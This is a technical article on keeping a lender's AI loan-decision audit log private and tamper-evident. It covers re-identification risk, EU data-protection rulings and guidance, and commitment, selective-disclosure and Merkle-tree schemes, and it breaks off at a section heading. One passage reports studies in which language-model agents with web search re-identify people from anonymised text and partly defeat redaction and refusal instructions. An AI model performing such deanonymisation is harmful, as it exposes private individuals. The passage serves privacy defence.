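The 43 per cent rate applies to people who made the news, so it can't be carried over to patients in general, let alone borrowers. But plenty of people know as much about a loan applicant as a newspaper reader knows about a crash victim. An ex-husband, an employer who supplied a payslip or an estate agent will know where the applicant lives, roughly what they earn and in which month they applied. A keyed hash over the ID number doesn't prevent any of them from using those details to identify the applicant's record.

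A pseudonym that stays the same makes a person easier to identify, because facts accumulate across its rows. Lermen and colleagues also cite a study in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95 per cent of people in mobile phone data. Three applications under one pseudonym give three dated addresses and incomes instead of one of each, and can also show a house move or a change of job that an acquaintance might remember.

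### Free text

Our lender also stores a free-text note and a reason for the decision. If a language model writes the reason, it will tend to repeat details it found relevant, such as "income from two winters as a ski instructor is too irregular". That sentence has no name to remove, but the work history could still help identify the applicant.

Until recently, it took a patient human to identify someone from such remarks. Lermen and colleagues tested how much of this work a language model can do. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the result to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67 per cent), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On two smaller sets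 of Reddit users, the agent identified between 25 and 52 per cent of the users.

The researchers point out that these people were easier to find than most because they had never tried to hide. They also tested the agent on real interviews in which scientists told Anthropic how they use AI. Anthropic had partly redacted the interviews before publishing them. The agent seemed to identify nine of the 33 scientists who talked about their past research. There is no answer key for those interviews, so the team checked the matches by hand and rejected two others.

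A separate experiment is closer to the case of a thief who has the lender's notes and a list of named people. It tried to match Hacker News accounts to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles. A language model extracted clues from the text, a similarity search produced a shortlist, and a stronger model reasoned about the candidates. When tuned so that 99 per cent of its answers were right, this method found 45.1 per cent of the matches, compared with 0.1 per cent for an adaptation of the older statistical method.

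Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built a re-identification test with known answers. A language model wrote mock interviews with 822 people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, using facts from their web pages. Names were removed, as were details such as the title of a book the speaker had written. People asked to tell these interviews from real ones did no better than chance. The five best of the 15 set-ups tested named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of interviews. Two of those five used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download, so a provider's safeguards would not necessarily stop a thief.

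The models' confidence ratings were a fairly good guide to which names were correct, so an attacker could use them to filter out wrong answers. In six of the set-ups with web search, 18 to 45 per cent of all the names offered were correct, compared with 89 to 97 per cent of those the model marked as high-confidence.

Wen and Li then tested defences on 143 interviews, chosen from those that at least one model had already cracked. The accuracy is the average over 12 set-ups.

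| Defence | Characters changed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.1% |
| Mask names, places and similar with a standard tool | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Remove the passages that a model trained on earlier attacks marks as revealing | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replace personal details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| Tell the attacking model not to identify anyone | 0 | 21.6% |

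The average makes the standard tool look more protective than it is. After masking, at least one set-up still named the right person in 85.3 per cent of these interviews, and a thief can try several models. False details worked better, but some models noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors. A lender couldn't use false details anyway, because that would falsify the evidence. The instruction in the last row works only if the attacker includes it. Even then, in 37 per cent of the cases where the models withheld the name, it had turned up in their searches.

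Both studies used people with a presence on the web, and interviews and forum posts are longer than a loan officer's remark. A retired bus driver who never posts online is much harder to find this way. But the acquaintance from the hospital study can identify someone from the note alone, without searching the web.

Redaction tools are also less reliable on kinds of text they were not trained on. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test on nurses' notes in which a model trained on other medical records found only 39 per cent of the names, while older dictionary-based tools found 97 per cent. A lender should at least test its tool on its own notes before relying on it. It would be simpler to leave the free text out of the auditor's copy and give the reason as a code from a fixed list. This works unless the note was an input to the model, in which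 case re-running the decision requires the note.

### Personal for one holder, anonymous for another

The GDPR applies to personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The keyed log is pseudonymised data, meaning that someone with extra information, here the key, can still link its rows to people. Whether that makes it personal data for a recipient without the key was disputed for years, and the leading case concerns a failed bank.

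In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of Spain's Banco Popular. It later invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. The SRB gave each comment a random code and sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had valued the bank. Only the SRB could match codes to names. Five people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, that nobody had told them Deloitte would get their comments.

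The EDPS agreed with them, reasoning that coded data are personal as long as somebody has the list. The EU's General Court annulled that decision because the EDPS had never asked whether Deloitte could identify anyone. On 4 September 2025, in *Case C-413/23 P*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back to it.

*The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (Chiara, 2025) calls the EDPS's successful appeal a Pyrrhic victory because the CJEU held, against the EDPS's argument, that pseudonymised data are not personal for everyone in every case. The data may not be personal for a recipient if the sender's safeguards really keep that recipient from identifying people, and the remaining risk is insignificant because identification is illegal or impossible in practice. But the court assessed the duty to tell people who will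 receive their data from the sender's perspective at the time of collection, so the SRB should have named Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

So our lender has to mention auditors in its privacy notice to applicants, even if it plans to send those auditors data they can't trace to a person.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this into the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would go further than the ruling, because data would not become personal for a holder merely because a later recipient could identify people. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the present definition instead and add standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

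For now, the most detailed reading of the law is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB is the board of Europe's data protection authorities, and it adopted this draft for public consultation on 7 July 2026. Its technical test has three criteria:

- **No record isolation.** The data contain no combination of values that belongs to just one person. A "record" here is everything in the data known to relate to the same person, so all the rows under one pseudonym count as a single record.
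- **No linkage.** Nobody can match a record to information about the same person held somewhere else. Data that nobody has recorded elsewhere, such as answers to an opinion survey without demographic questions, are likely to pass.
- **No inference.** Nobody can use the data to draw a conclusion about one particular person that affects their interests and that depends on their own data. One way to check is to anonymise the file twice, once with that person's records and once without. If the conclusion follows from both versions, it comes from the population at large.

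Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, so the holder has to check whether anyone could really single a person out. Under what the EDPB calls the simplified approach, the holder asks whether identification is possible at all, regardless of who has the data. Under the contextual approach, the holder asks whether each likely recipient could identify someone.

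Under the simplified approach, the lender's keyed log fails all three tests. Hardly any two applicants share a birthday, postcode and income, and a model score with six decimal places would single out most of them by itself. Someone with a voter list or a stolen customer file could link the records to names and infer that a particular person was refused a loan. By contrast, in an EDPB example, a bank learns from old loan data which kinds of borrower default and applies this to a new applicant. The file can still pass because that inference is about someone who was never in it.

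The lender could make a coarser copy that leaves out pseudonyms and notes and groups applicants into seven age bands, ten regions and five income bands. That gives 350 combinations, with an average of about 286 applicants each. But a combination such as young people with high incomes in the smallest region may contain only one applicant, and the EDPB treats a dataset as personal if even some of the people in it remain identifiable, unless the holder handles their records separately. A combination with 12 applicants is also a problem if the lender refused all 12, because anyone who knows that a friend is among them then knows that the friend was refused.

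Merging or dropping the small combinations might well make the coarse copy anonymous. An auditor could use it to compare approval rates between age bands, but not to re-run the model, which takes the exact income and postcode as inputs.

### The hired auditor, the researcher and the regulator

Suppose the lender sends three auditors the same keyed log, with the ID numbers replaced by pseudonyms and everything else left in.

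An auditor hired to analyse data on the lender's behalf holds personal data, even without the key. The EDPB judges anyone who processes data for someone else from the client's point of view, and the lender can identify its applicants. Its example is a shop that sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The auditing firm therefore takes on the GDPR's duties for processors, such as keeping the data secure. The CJEU left this point open in the Deloitte case because the EDPS did not argue until the appeal that Deloitte was working on the SRB's behalf, which was too late. *Identifiability, as a Data Risk* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025), which predates the ruling, gives another reason for the same result. The SRB was going to use Deloitte's analysis of the coded comments to settle the claims of people it could name, so the analysis would affect those people. An audit that leads the lender to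 reopen certain refusals would likewise affect applicants the lender can name.

Whether data are personal is assessed separately for an independent researcher, who chooses the questions and methods. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends patient records to an institute for research that the institute directs. The records identify nobody by themselves, and whether they are personal for the institute depends on what the institute could do with them. Our researcher has no key, but has birthdays, postcodes, incomes and notes, along with web search and any lists that are lawfully available. The EDPB expects AI agents to make identification even easier, and it warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motive. A promise in the contract is not enough either, because the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as a prohibition by law and accepts it only as a supplement to technical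 measures. A researcher who has this log almost certainly holds personal data. A researcher who has only the coarse copy probably doesn't, as long as they keep it to themselves. If they are likely to pass it on to someone who can identify people in it, the data become personal for the researcher too.

The log is personal data for a regulator with the power to demand the key as soon as it arrives, even if the regulator never uses that power. The EDPB regards any legal route to the missing information as a means that someone is reasonably likely to use. This follows the CJEU's judgment in *Breyer*, about German government websites that stored visitors' IP addresses. As Stalla-Bourdillon recounts, the site operators couldn't name the visitors themselves, but after an attack they could go to the authorities, who could get the names from the internet provider. This was enough to make the addresses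 personal data for the operators.

A regulator can still audit the log, but it must secure the log and delete it on time like any other holder of personal data. If the lender keeps the key until a complaint requires it, the log's legal status doesn't change, but a thief who breaks into the regulator gets the pseudonyms without the key. The risk is that when the regulator asks for the key, the lender has lost it or pretends to have lost it.

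## Committing to a decision record and opening part of it

A pseudonym hides the ID number but leaves the other eight fields readable to anyone who has the log. The lender could keep all nine fields out of the log by instead publishing a commitment to each one on the day of the decision. A commitment is a value that hides a piece of data and prevents the lender from substituting different data later. To open a commitment, the lender reveals the data and a secret random value called the nonce, and the auditor checks that the two match the commitment.

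*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) says a commitment must be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning nobody can open it to different data. The paper considers companies that commit to facts about an AI model, such as its training data, and later open the commitment to a regulator. For a loan decision, hiding keeps people who read the log from learning the applicant's data, and binding keeps the lender from deceiving an auditor by changing a refusal to an approval after a complaint.

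### The hash commitment

Anyone who sees a plain SHA-256 hash of the decision field alone can recover the decision by hashing "approved" and "refused" and checking which one matches. The hash is also the same for every refused applicant.

So the lender draws a fresh nonce of 128 random bits for each decision and publishes

C = H(record, nonce)

An outsider who wants to test "refused" now has to guess the nonce too. At the RTX 5090's 27.7 billion hashes a second, trying every nonce would take about 4 × 10²⁰ years for each of the two answers. Two refused applicants also get unrelated commitments. To open a commitment, the lender sends the auditor the word "refused" and the nonce, and the auditor hashes them and checks that the result matches the commitment.

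The commitment is binding as long as the lender can't find two inputs with the same hash, and hiding as long as nobody finds a shortcut through SHA-256 that avoids trying the nonces. Nobody has done either, but nobody has proved that either is infeasible. With unlimited computing power, an outsider could find the answer by trying all 2¹²⁸ nonces. Some nonce would fit the true answer, and almost certainly none would fit the false one, because there are 2²⁵⁶ possible hash values and only 2¹²⁸ nonces to try.

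### The Pedersen commitment

The Pedersen commitment, which has the name of the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, makes hiding unconditional. It uses a group, which is a set of numbers that you can multiply together without ever leaving the set. The group has a prime number q of members, and g and h are two public members of it. To commit to a number m, the lender draws a random r between 0 and q − 1 and publishes

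C = g^m h^r

A small example shows why this hides m perfectly. The calculation multiplies numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. With g = 2 and h = 3, this gives a group of 11 members. The value of m is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The lender approves an applicant, draws r = 2, and publishes 2¹ × 3² = 18. But 2⁰ × 3⁹ = 19,683 also leaves a remainder of 18, so the commitment could be an approval with r = 2 or a refusal with r = 9. Both values of r were equally likely, so even unlimited computing power can't determine which it was. The same holds for every possible m in a group of any size, because exactly one r fits each m.

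But if a refusal also fits, why can't the lender open the commitment as one? To do so it would have to find the 9. Because h is a member of the group, it equals g^x for some number x, and two openings (m, r) and (m′, r′) of the same commitment give x away:

x = (m − m′) ÷ (r′ − r), working with remainders after dividing by q

In the example this is 1 ÷ 7, which is 8, because 7 × 8 = 56 leaves 1 when divided by 11. As a check, 2⁸ = 256 leaves 3 when divided by 23, and 3 is h. Finding x from g and h is called the discrete logarithm problem. It is easy in a group of 11 members, but nobody knows a practical way to do it in the groups of around 2²⁵⁵ members that real systems use. A lender that could open a commitment in two ways would have solved this problem.

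| | Hash commitment | Pedersen commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Holds unless someone finds a shortcut through the hash function | Unconditional, if r is random and secret |
| Binding | Holds unless someone finds two inputs with the same hash | Holds unless someone finds x |

No commitment can be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding. A perfectly hiding commitment has a valid opening for every possible value, and someone with enough computing power can find them all. Pedersen commitments, which hide unconditionally, seem better for an audit log, because binding only has to last until the auditor has finished, while the applicant's data has to stay hidden as long as any copy of the log exists. A lender with a large quantum computer could compute x and open its old commitments to any value, but it would still learn nothing from commitments that other people had made.

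Pedersen commitments also allow the lender to open a total without opening its parts. If a second approved applicant gets r = 3, the commitment is 2 × 27 = 54, or 8. Multiplying the two commitments gives 18 × 8 = 144, or 6, which is a valid commitment to the sum because 2² × 3⁵ = 972 also leaves 6. The lender can therefore add up 100,000 decisions and 100,000 values of r, reveal only the two sums, and show the auditor how many applicants it approved. The auditor still needs a proof that each hidden number is 0 or 1, because a lender could commit to 50 for one applicant and inflate the count.

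### Mistakes that break a commitment

Most mistakes involve the nonce. One graphics card can try every 32-bit nonce with both answers in a third of a second. The same search with a 64-bit nonce would take the card about 42 years. At the rental price Hive Systems reports, that would cost roughly $200,000 for one applicant's decision, too much for most thieves but not for everyone. A long nonce doesn't help if someone can predict it, for example because the software derives it from the clock.

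Reusing a nonce is also dangerous. If the lender uses one nonce for all of a day's decisions, equal decisions again have equal commitments. Once the lender opens one commitment to an auditor, the auditor knows the nonce and can work out each of that day's other decisions in at most two guesses.

With Pedersen commitments, reusing the random value r reveals information even if the lender never opens a commitment. If the lender uses the same r for incomes of 41,000 and 38,000, dividing the first commitment by the second cancels h^r and leaves g^3000. An outsider can find the difference by computing g¹, g², g³ and so on until one matches, which is very fast for amounts of this size. Anyone who knows one applicant's income then knows the other's.

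Developers may want to avoid storing nonces by computing each one from a master key K, say as HMAC(K, record number and field name). This hides the data from people who don't have K, but if an applicant asks for erasure, the lender can't effectively delete that person's nonces, because it can recompute them for as long as K exists. Storing random nonces takes little space. Nine fields for 100,000 applicants need 14.4 MB.

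Other mistakes let the lender cheat. If the software joins the value and the nonce into one string without marking where the value ends, an income of 4,100 with a nonce starting in 0 produces the same string as an income of 41,000 with that 0 removed from the nonce. A fixed nonce length prevents this.

Shortening the hash to save space can let the lender change a decision after committing to it. With 64-bit hashes, the lender can try about 4 billion nonces with "approved" and as many with "refused", and expect to find one of each with the same hash. This takes under a second of hashing. The lender can then publish that hash and later open it as either decision.

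If the lender chooses h itself in a Pedersen commitment, it could pick x first, compute h = g^x, and then open the same commitment to any value. The usual precaution is to derive g and h by hashing a public text, so that nobody knows x.

### One commitment per field

If the lender makes one commitment to the whole record, it can only open the whole record. An auditor who wants the decision would get the birthday and the note as well. The answer is to commit to each field separately:

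1. For each of the nine fields, the lender draws a nonce and hashes it together with the field's name and value.
2. It puts the nine hashes into a list with the date and a random receipt number, signs the list, and gives it to the auditor. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone can check with the matching public key.
3. When the auditor asks for the decision and the model version, the lender sends these two values with their names and nonces.
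4. The auditor hashes each one, finds the result in the list, and checks the signature.

The auditor learns nothing about the other seven fields except that they exist. The lender signs all nine hashes together because, with separate signatures, it could answer a question about one applicant with another's income. The field name is included so that the lender cannot present a 0 from one field as a 0 from another.

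A successful check shows that the lender fixed these values when it handed over the list, but not that they were true. If the lender recorded a false income or a polite but untrue reason on the day of the decision, the check will still succeed. The applicant is best placed to notice, so it makes sense for the lender to send each applicant the signed list and all nine openings with the decision letter. The applicant can then compare the recorded income with the one they submitted. They can also show an ombudsman the decision and the reason without revealing anything else or needing the lender's help. This solves a problem with keyed pseudonyms, where a lender that alone held the key could deny that an applicant's row existed.

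The fields an auditor opens can identify people even when most of the record stays hidden. If the auditor asks for date of birth, postcode and income, those three fields together will identify most applicants, as they do in a keyed log. Asking for only the decision and the model version on all 100,000 records reveals little more than how many applicants each version approved.

### SD-JWT and BBS

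Existing standards for this method mainly cover digital credentials, such as a driving licence on a phone. An issuer signs the credential, the holder keeps it, and a verifier sees the fields the holder chooses to show. For the decision record, the lender is the issuer, the lender or the applicant is the holder, and the auditor is the verifier.

Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025) define the SD-JWT format in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*. It works almost exactly as in the steps above. They call the random values salts, but these stay secret until the holder opens the field, so they are nonces in the sense used here. The format's rules prevent most of the mistakes already described. Each field needs its own salt, with at least 128 random bits recommended. The hash covers the exact string that the holder later sends, so two computers can't disagree about how to write the value. The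 issuer also has to shuffle the hashes, and should add decoys where the presence of a field would reveal something. If the lender writes notes only about applicants in difficulty, a ninth hash identifies those applicants, so the lender should commit to an empty note for everyone else.

Fett and colleagues require a hash function for which nobody can find a second input with the same hash as a given input, but they only recommend one for which nobody can find any two inputs with the same hash. An issuer who could find two such inputs could sign one record with two meanings. This hardly matters for a driving licence, because the issuing authority has no reason to do so. The lender does have a reason, so an auditor should treat the recommendation as compulsory. Ordinary SHA-256 satisfies it.

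BBS takes its name from the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham. Looker, Kalos and colleagues (2026), in *The BBS Signature Scheme*, specify a signature that covers many fields at once and lets the holder prove things about it without showing it. The signer combines the fields much as a Pedersen commitment does, with a separate public group member H for each:

B = P · Q^d · H₁^m₁ · H₂^m₂ · … · H₉^m₉

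Here m₁ to m₉ are the fields as numbers, P and Q are fixed, and d summarises public context such as the signer's key. The signature consists of A = B^(1/(s+e)) and e, where s is the secret key and e is a number the signer derives from s and the fields. The signature is 80 bytes however many fields there are.

To open two fields, the holder scrambles A with fresh random numbers and produces a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the holder knows a valid signature on a record with these values in these two places, and reveals nothing else about the signature or the hidden fields.

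The formula for B has no random h^r, so a bare BBS signature is not a hiding commitment. Someone who has the signature and knows every field except the decision can test "approved" and "refused" against it. The lender should therefore keep the signatures out of the log, or add a random tenth field to the fields it signs. The proofs hide the undisclosed fields unconditionally, even from the signer, but only if each proof uses fresh randomness. If the software uses the same random numbers in two proofs, anyone who sees both may be able to compute the hidden fields.

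| | SD-JWT | BBS |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor sees of a hidden field | Its salted hash | Nothing, except that a field is there |
| Size with 2 of 9 fields open | 384 bytes | 496 bytes |
| Size with 7 of 9 fields open | 464 bytes | 336 bytes |
| Can two auditors tell that they saw the same record? | Yes, from the hashes and signature | Not from the proof |
| After someone builds a large quantum computer | The issuer can switch to a resistant signature | Hidden fields stay hidden, but anyone with the computer can forge signatures |

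The sizes exclude the opened values, and for SD-JWT they assume 32-byte hashes and a 64-byte signature. A BBS proof takes 272 bytes plus 32 for each hidden field. Converting the data to text enlarges SD-JWT more than BBS. With either method, 100,000 records still take well under 100 MB, so the lender has little reason to choose between them based on size.

Linkability matters more, because an SD-JWT shows the same hashes and signature every time it is presented. As Fett and colleagues point out, two verifiers can tell by comparing them that they have seen the same credential, even if the holder opened no fields for either. If one auditor gets the postcodes and another gets the incomes, they can join the two. The suggested remedy is for the issuer to make a batch of copies, each with new salts, and for the holder to use a different one for each verifier. This doesn't stop verifiers who collude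 with the issuer from tracing a copy.

A BBS proof is clearly better for a person showing a licence in different shops, but its advantage is less clear for an audit. If the auditor asks for proofs of 100,000 decisions, a dishonest lender could produce 100,000 valid proofs from one approved application, all looking different, and the auditor couldn't tell. With SD-JWT, the auditor would see the repeated hashes, provided they insist on a single copy of each record. If the lender makes a fresh copy for each auditor, as the batch method allows, it could write "approved" in one copy and "refused" in another.

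The auditor could ask the lender to open the receipt number in every BBS proof, but that makes the records linkable again. In *BBS per Verifier Linkability*, Kalos and Bernstein (2026) are working on an extension for verifiers who need to track the proofs they receive. It would let an auditor count distinct records, but the proofs still couldn't be used to match those records with another auditor's.

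### How far the standards and the EU wallet have got

SD-JWT is ready to use. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published it as a Proposed Standard in November 2025.

A lender that adopted BBS now would be building on a draft specification that has moved slowly. In March 2025 Greg Bernstein, who works on BBS, told a web standards group that it had been through expert review and that they hoped to reach the last call for comments (W3C, *Data Integrity meeting summary for 2025-03-14*, 2025). Sixteen months later, in *BBS Core, Pseudonyms & Blind BBS*, Bernstein, Kalos and colleagues (2026) were asking whether to seek another round of review. The January 2026 draft had expired twelve days earlier. BBS also depends on a separate specification of elliptic curves, whose editors proposed in slides from the same month to open its last call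 in October (IETF, 2026).

*JWP-BBS* (Bormann, 2026) describes a credential built on BBS that gives the verifier fresh Pedersen commitments to chosen fields. The holder can then attach a separate proof, for example that an undisclosed income is above a threshold.

The EU Digital Identity Wallet, an app for keeping official credentials and showing parts of them, may bring BBS into wide use. Bernstein and colleagues report that wallet specifications are considering it and that ETSI, a European standards body, is writing standards for zero-knowledge proofs in the wallet. Every EU member state must offer at least one wallet within 24 months of the first implementing rules. In *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, Estonia's Information System Authority gives the expected deadline as the end of 2026.

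Reports on progress this year conflict. The Council of the EU found that all member states were developing wallets, and rated this the only one of its 42 recommendations on digital policy with significant progress. In April, Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets this year* (2026) quoted the EU's cybersecurity agency as saying that no country had a certified or working wallet early in the year. Biometric Update's *Will the EUDI Wallet be ready in 2026?* (December 2025) reported that the Netherlands had already signalled it would probably miss the date and that Bulgaria had not begun work on a state wallet. The Council and the agency may both be right, since the Council was describing development and the agency deployment.

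A wallet would be a natural place for an applicant to keep the openings of a loan decision. But wallet use is voluntary, so the lender will always have to serve people without one. A file attached to a letter would serve the same purpose.

### Erasure by deleting the opening

An audit log works because nobody can remove entries from it unnoticed, but the GDPR requires the lender to delete personal data it no longer needs. With commitments, the lender can meet both requirements by deleting the record and the nonces while the log keeps the commitments, which nobody can then link to a person.

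The most detailed official treatment is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), adopted on 7 July. A blockchain is a log that many computers copy and extend by agreed rules, which makes deletion very hard. Some of the guidelines don't apply to a chain that one organisation runs for itself. But deletion from the lender's log also becomes hard once auditors hold copies, and the board expects its protective measures to be useful for any blockchain. It doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to comply with the GDPR.

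The board considers each thing the chain could contain. The right-hand column below shows what remains after the lender deletes everything it keeps outside the log.

| In the log | EDPB's view | After deletion outside the log |
|---|---|---|
| The data in plain text | Strongly discouraged | Still readable |
| Encrypted data | Personal data | Unintelligible, until someone breaks the encryption or if the key had leaked |
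| Hash without a secret | Generally not enough protection on a public chain | Anyone can still test guesses |
| Salted or keyed hash | Personal data | Should be unlinkable, if the hash function holds and the secret never leaked |
| Perfectly hiding commitment | A way to avoid storing data that directly identify people | "Useless": nobody can recover or recognise the data |

The last two rows reflect a mathematical difference between the methods. Once r is deleted, a Pedersen commitment is equally consistent with "approved" and "refused". A salted hash with a 128-bit salt is still consistent with only one of them, and only the amount of computing required prevents anyone from finding out which. In practice the difference is small, and with either method the lender's deletion fails if a copy of the salt or of r survives in a backup. But if someone breaks SHA-256 in thirty years, when copies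 of the log are still around, the salted hashes could reveal the decisions, while the Pedersen commitments would not.

The guidelines are less consistent on hashes than the table suggests. The EDPB lists a keyed hash among the acceptable forms for data that must go on a chain, as a proof of existence, but in the passage on erasure it advises against putting hashed personal data on a chain at all. The board also doesn't say outright whether a perfectly hiding commitment is personal data while its opening still exists. By its reasoning about keyed hashes, the commitment should be personal data, at least for the lender. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the final text differs little from the 2025 draft, and considers it a missed opportunity to explain when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous after the Deloitte ruling. A lender that can choose would be safer with Pedersen commitments.

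It also has to consider the data stored next to them. The list in the log carries a date and a receipt number, and if the lender's email archive still has the letter with that receipt number, the row can be traced to a known person. The EDPB applies retention periods to such identifiers as well as to the contents.

Correcting a record raises a related problem. Suppose a clerk typed an income of 14,000 instead of 41,000 and the system refused the loan. The applicant has a right to have the error corrected, but the auditor needs the wrong figure because it explains the refusal. The lender can add a second record with the right income and keep the first. The EDPB accepts this in some cases and expects erasure in others. Slaughter and May would have liked the EDPB to explain what that means in practice.

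### What the auditor loses

Once the lender has deleted an opening, the commitment is no longer evidence of anything about that applicant. The EDPB similarly says that, after such a deletion, transactions on a blockchain lose all their meaning and remain only so that others can check the rest of the chain.

A lender can therefore use data-retention limits as a plausible excuse for hiding decisions. Suppose an auditor in 2029 finds 100,000 commitments from 2026, of which the lender can open 70,000. The other 30,000 may belong to people whose data had reached the end of its retention period, or they may be refusals that the lender would rather not discuss. The auditor cannot tell which from the commitments alone.

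A few practices make this kind of concealment harder. The lender can fix a deletion schedule in advance and delete whole months at a time, so that a missing record stands out in a month that should be intact. When it deletes a single record early at the applicant's request, it can log the receipt number, the date and the ground for deletion. The auditor can calculate totals before the deletion deadline and keep them, since they contain no personal data if the groups are large enough. These practices don't help with questions first raised after the relevant records have been deleted.

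Committing to each field separately also lets the lender set a separate deletion deadline for each. The EDPB tells organisations to set the retention period for each piece of data according to its purpose. The lender might delete the openings of the note and the date of birth first, and keep those of the decision and the model version for years. An auditor could still compare the approval rates of two model versions long after the lender had lost the means to identify the applicants, including any way to trace them from the receipt numbers.

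How long the lender should keep the rest depends on the law in question. The AI Act's minimum for logs is six months, but the EDPB notes in a footnote that anti-money-laundering law requires certain firms to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends, which means at least 30 years for a 25-year mortgage. An older directive applies until the new EU regulation takes over in July 2027. Anti-money-laundering law covers who the customer was and what they paid, and gives the lender no obvious reason to keep a model score or a clerk's note for that long. A refused applicant may never have had a business relationship with the lender. So the law may require the lender to keep successful applicants' data for decades but let it delete the refusals after six months, even though a discrimination audit most needs the refusals.

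### Who should hold the openings

Fett and colleagues advise credential issuers and verifiers not to store the signed credential or its openings after use. Anyone can check that leaked signed data is genuine, which makes the leak worse than a leak of unsigned data. They allow exceptions for strong requirements such as legal audits, if the storage is secure and someone has assessed the effect on privacy. An audit log falls under this exception.

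Giving an auditor only the nonces while the lender keeps the data does little to protect that data. With a nonce and its commitment, the auditor can guess the decision or the ID number as easily as from a plain hash. Only fields that are hard to guess, such as a long note, stay hidden. Anyone who holds the nonces effectively holds most of the file, and has to secure and delete them accordingly.

If only the lender holds the openings, it decides which evidence survives. Giving the auditor a full set creates a second place for a thief to break in, as at 700Credit. The applicants' own copies are the safest addition, because each person holds only their own record and a thief would have to rob them one at a time. But people lose letters, and those who never suspected discrimination won't have kept theirs, so an audit that relied on these copies would cover only a small and unrepresentative part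 of the file.

For the rest, the lender could encrypt each applicant's openings under a separate key and use secret sharing to split that key into three parts, held by the lender, the auditor and a trustee. Any two parts can rebuild the key, but one alone reveals nothing. The lender can't destroy the evidence by losing its part, since the auditor and the trustee can still open the record together. A thief would have to steal two parts to open it. After the retention period, the record can't be recovered once two of the three holders have deleted their parts.

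This arrangement takes more administration than computing, because three organisations have to delete on time and the lender still needs its ordinary working copy while the loan is running. Nobody can prove to an applicant that the working copy has been deleted. But the lender can no longer decide alone that a record has become unreadable, which probably makes the arrangement worth the trouble for an auditor.

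## Logs that show altered or missing records

The lender now has a signed list of nine hashes for every decision, and so far the auditor has had to receive each list on the day of the decision. With a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, an outside party can instead store a single 32-byte value for the whole log. Any later change to the log would produce a different value.

The lender hashes each list, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the top value, remains. With 100,000 decisions, the first round leaves 50,000 hashes, the second leaves 25,000, and the seventeenth leaves one. If a round has an odd number of hashes, the last one moves up unpaired. Changing any list changes every hash above it. Each evening the lender sends the regulator the latest top value and the number of records. The top value reveals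 nothing about any applicant.

Building and signing a tree over the records takes little computing. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) did both for 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds on one Apple computer.

### Seventeen hashes for one record

Suppose an applicant wants to know whether their refusal, record number 12,345, is in the log:

1. The applicant hashes the list that came with the decision letter.
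2. The lender sends 17 hashes from the tree. The first belongs to record 12,346, the second covers the next pair of records, the third the next group of four, and so on.
3. The applicant joins their own hash to the first one and hashes the result, joins that to the second, and continues. After 16 rounds the result covers the first 65,536 records. The seventeenth hash covers the other 34,464.
4. The applicant compares the final result with the top value that the regulator holds.

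This proof, called an inclusion proof, takes 17 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 544 bytes. A log twice as long would need only one more hash. The last 1,696 records need 10 to 13 hashes because their part of the tree is shallower. To fake a proof for a record that isn't in the log, the lender would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

The regulator also wants to know that the lender only adds to the log. Suppose the log had 50,000 records at the end of June and 100,000 at the end of December, and the regulator has both top values. The first 50,000 records divide into blocks of 32,768, 16,384, 512, 256, 64 and 16, and the tree has one hash for each block. The lender sends these six hashes and eight more that cover the later records. The regulator checks that the six hashes combine to give the June value and that all 14 combine to give the December value. If both checks pass, the first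 50,000 records are the same in both trees, because the same six hashes go into both results. This consistency proof takes 448 bytes.

### Certificate Transparency

The web has used such logs for years. When you visit your bank's site, your browser checks a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that the site's key belongs to that address. Some of the hundreds of authorities have issued certificates that let attackers impersonate other people's sites.

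Certificate Transparency makes authorities publish the certificates they issue. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) describes how an authority submits each certificate to public logs, which are Merkle trees. A log returns a signed timestamp that commits it to adding the certificate within a fixed time, typically up to 24 hours. The main browsers reject certificates without at least two such timestamps. Services called monitors download the logs, check that no entries have been changed or removed, and alert site owners to new certificates in their name. Researchers found several improper certificates issued by Symantec this way.

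Only a site's owner can tell a false certificate from one they ordered. Checking a lender's log also depends on what outsiders know, because the applicant is often the only person outside the lender who knows that they applied. Certificates are public, so anyone can run a monitor, but nobody should be able to browse loan refusals.

### Changed, deleted and back-dated records

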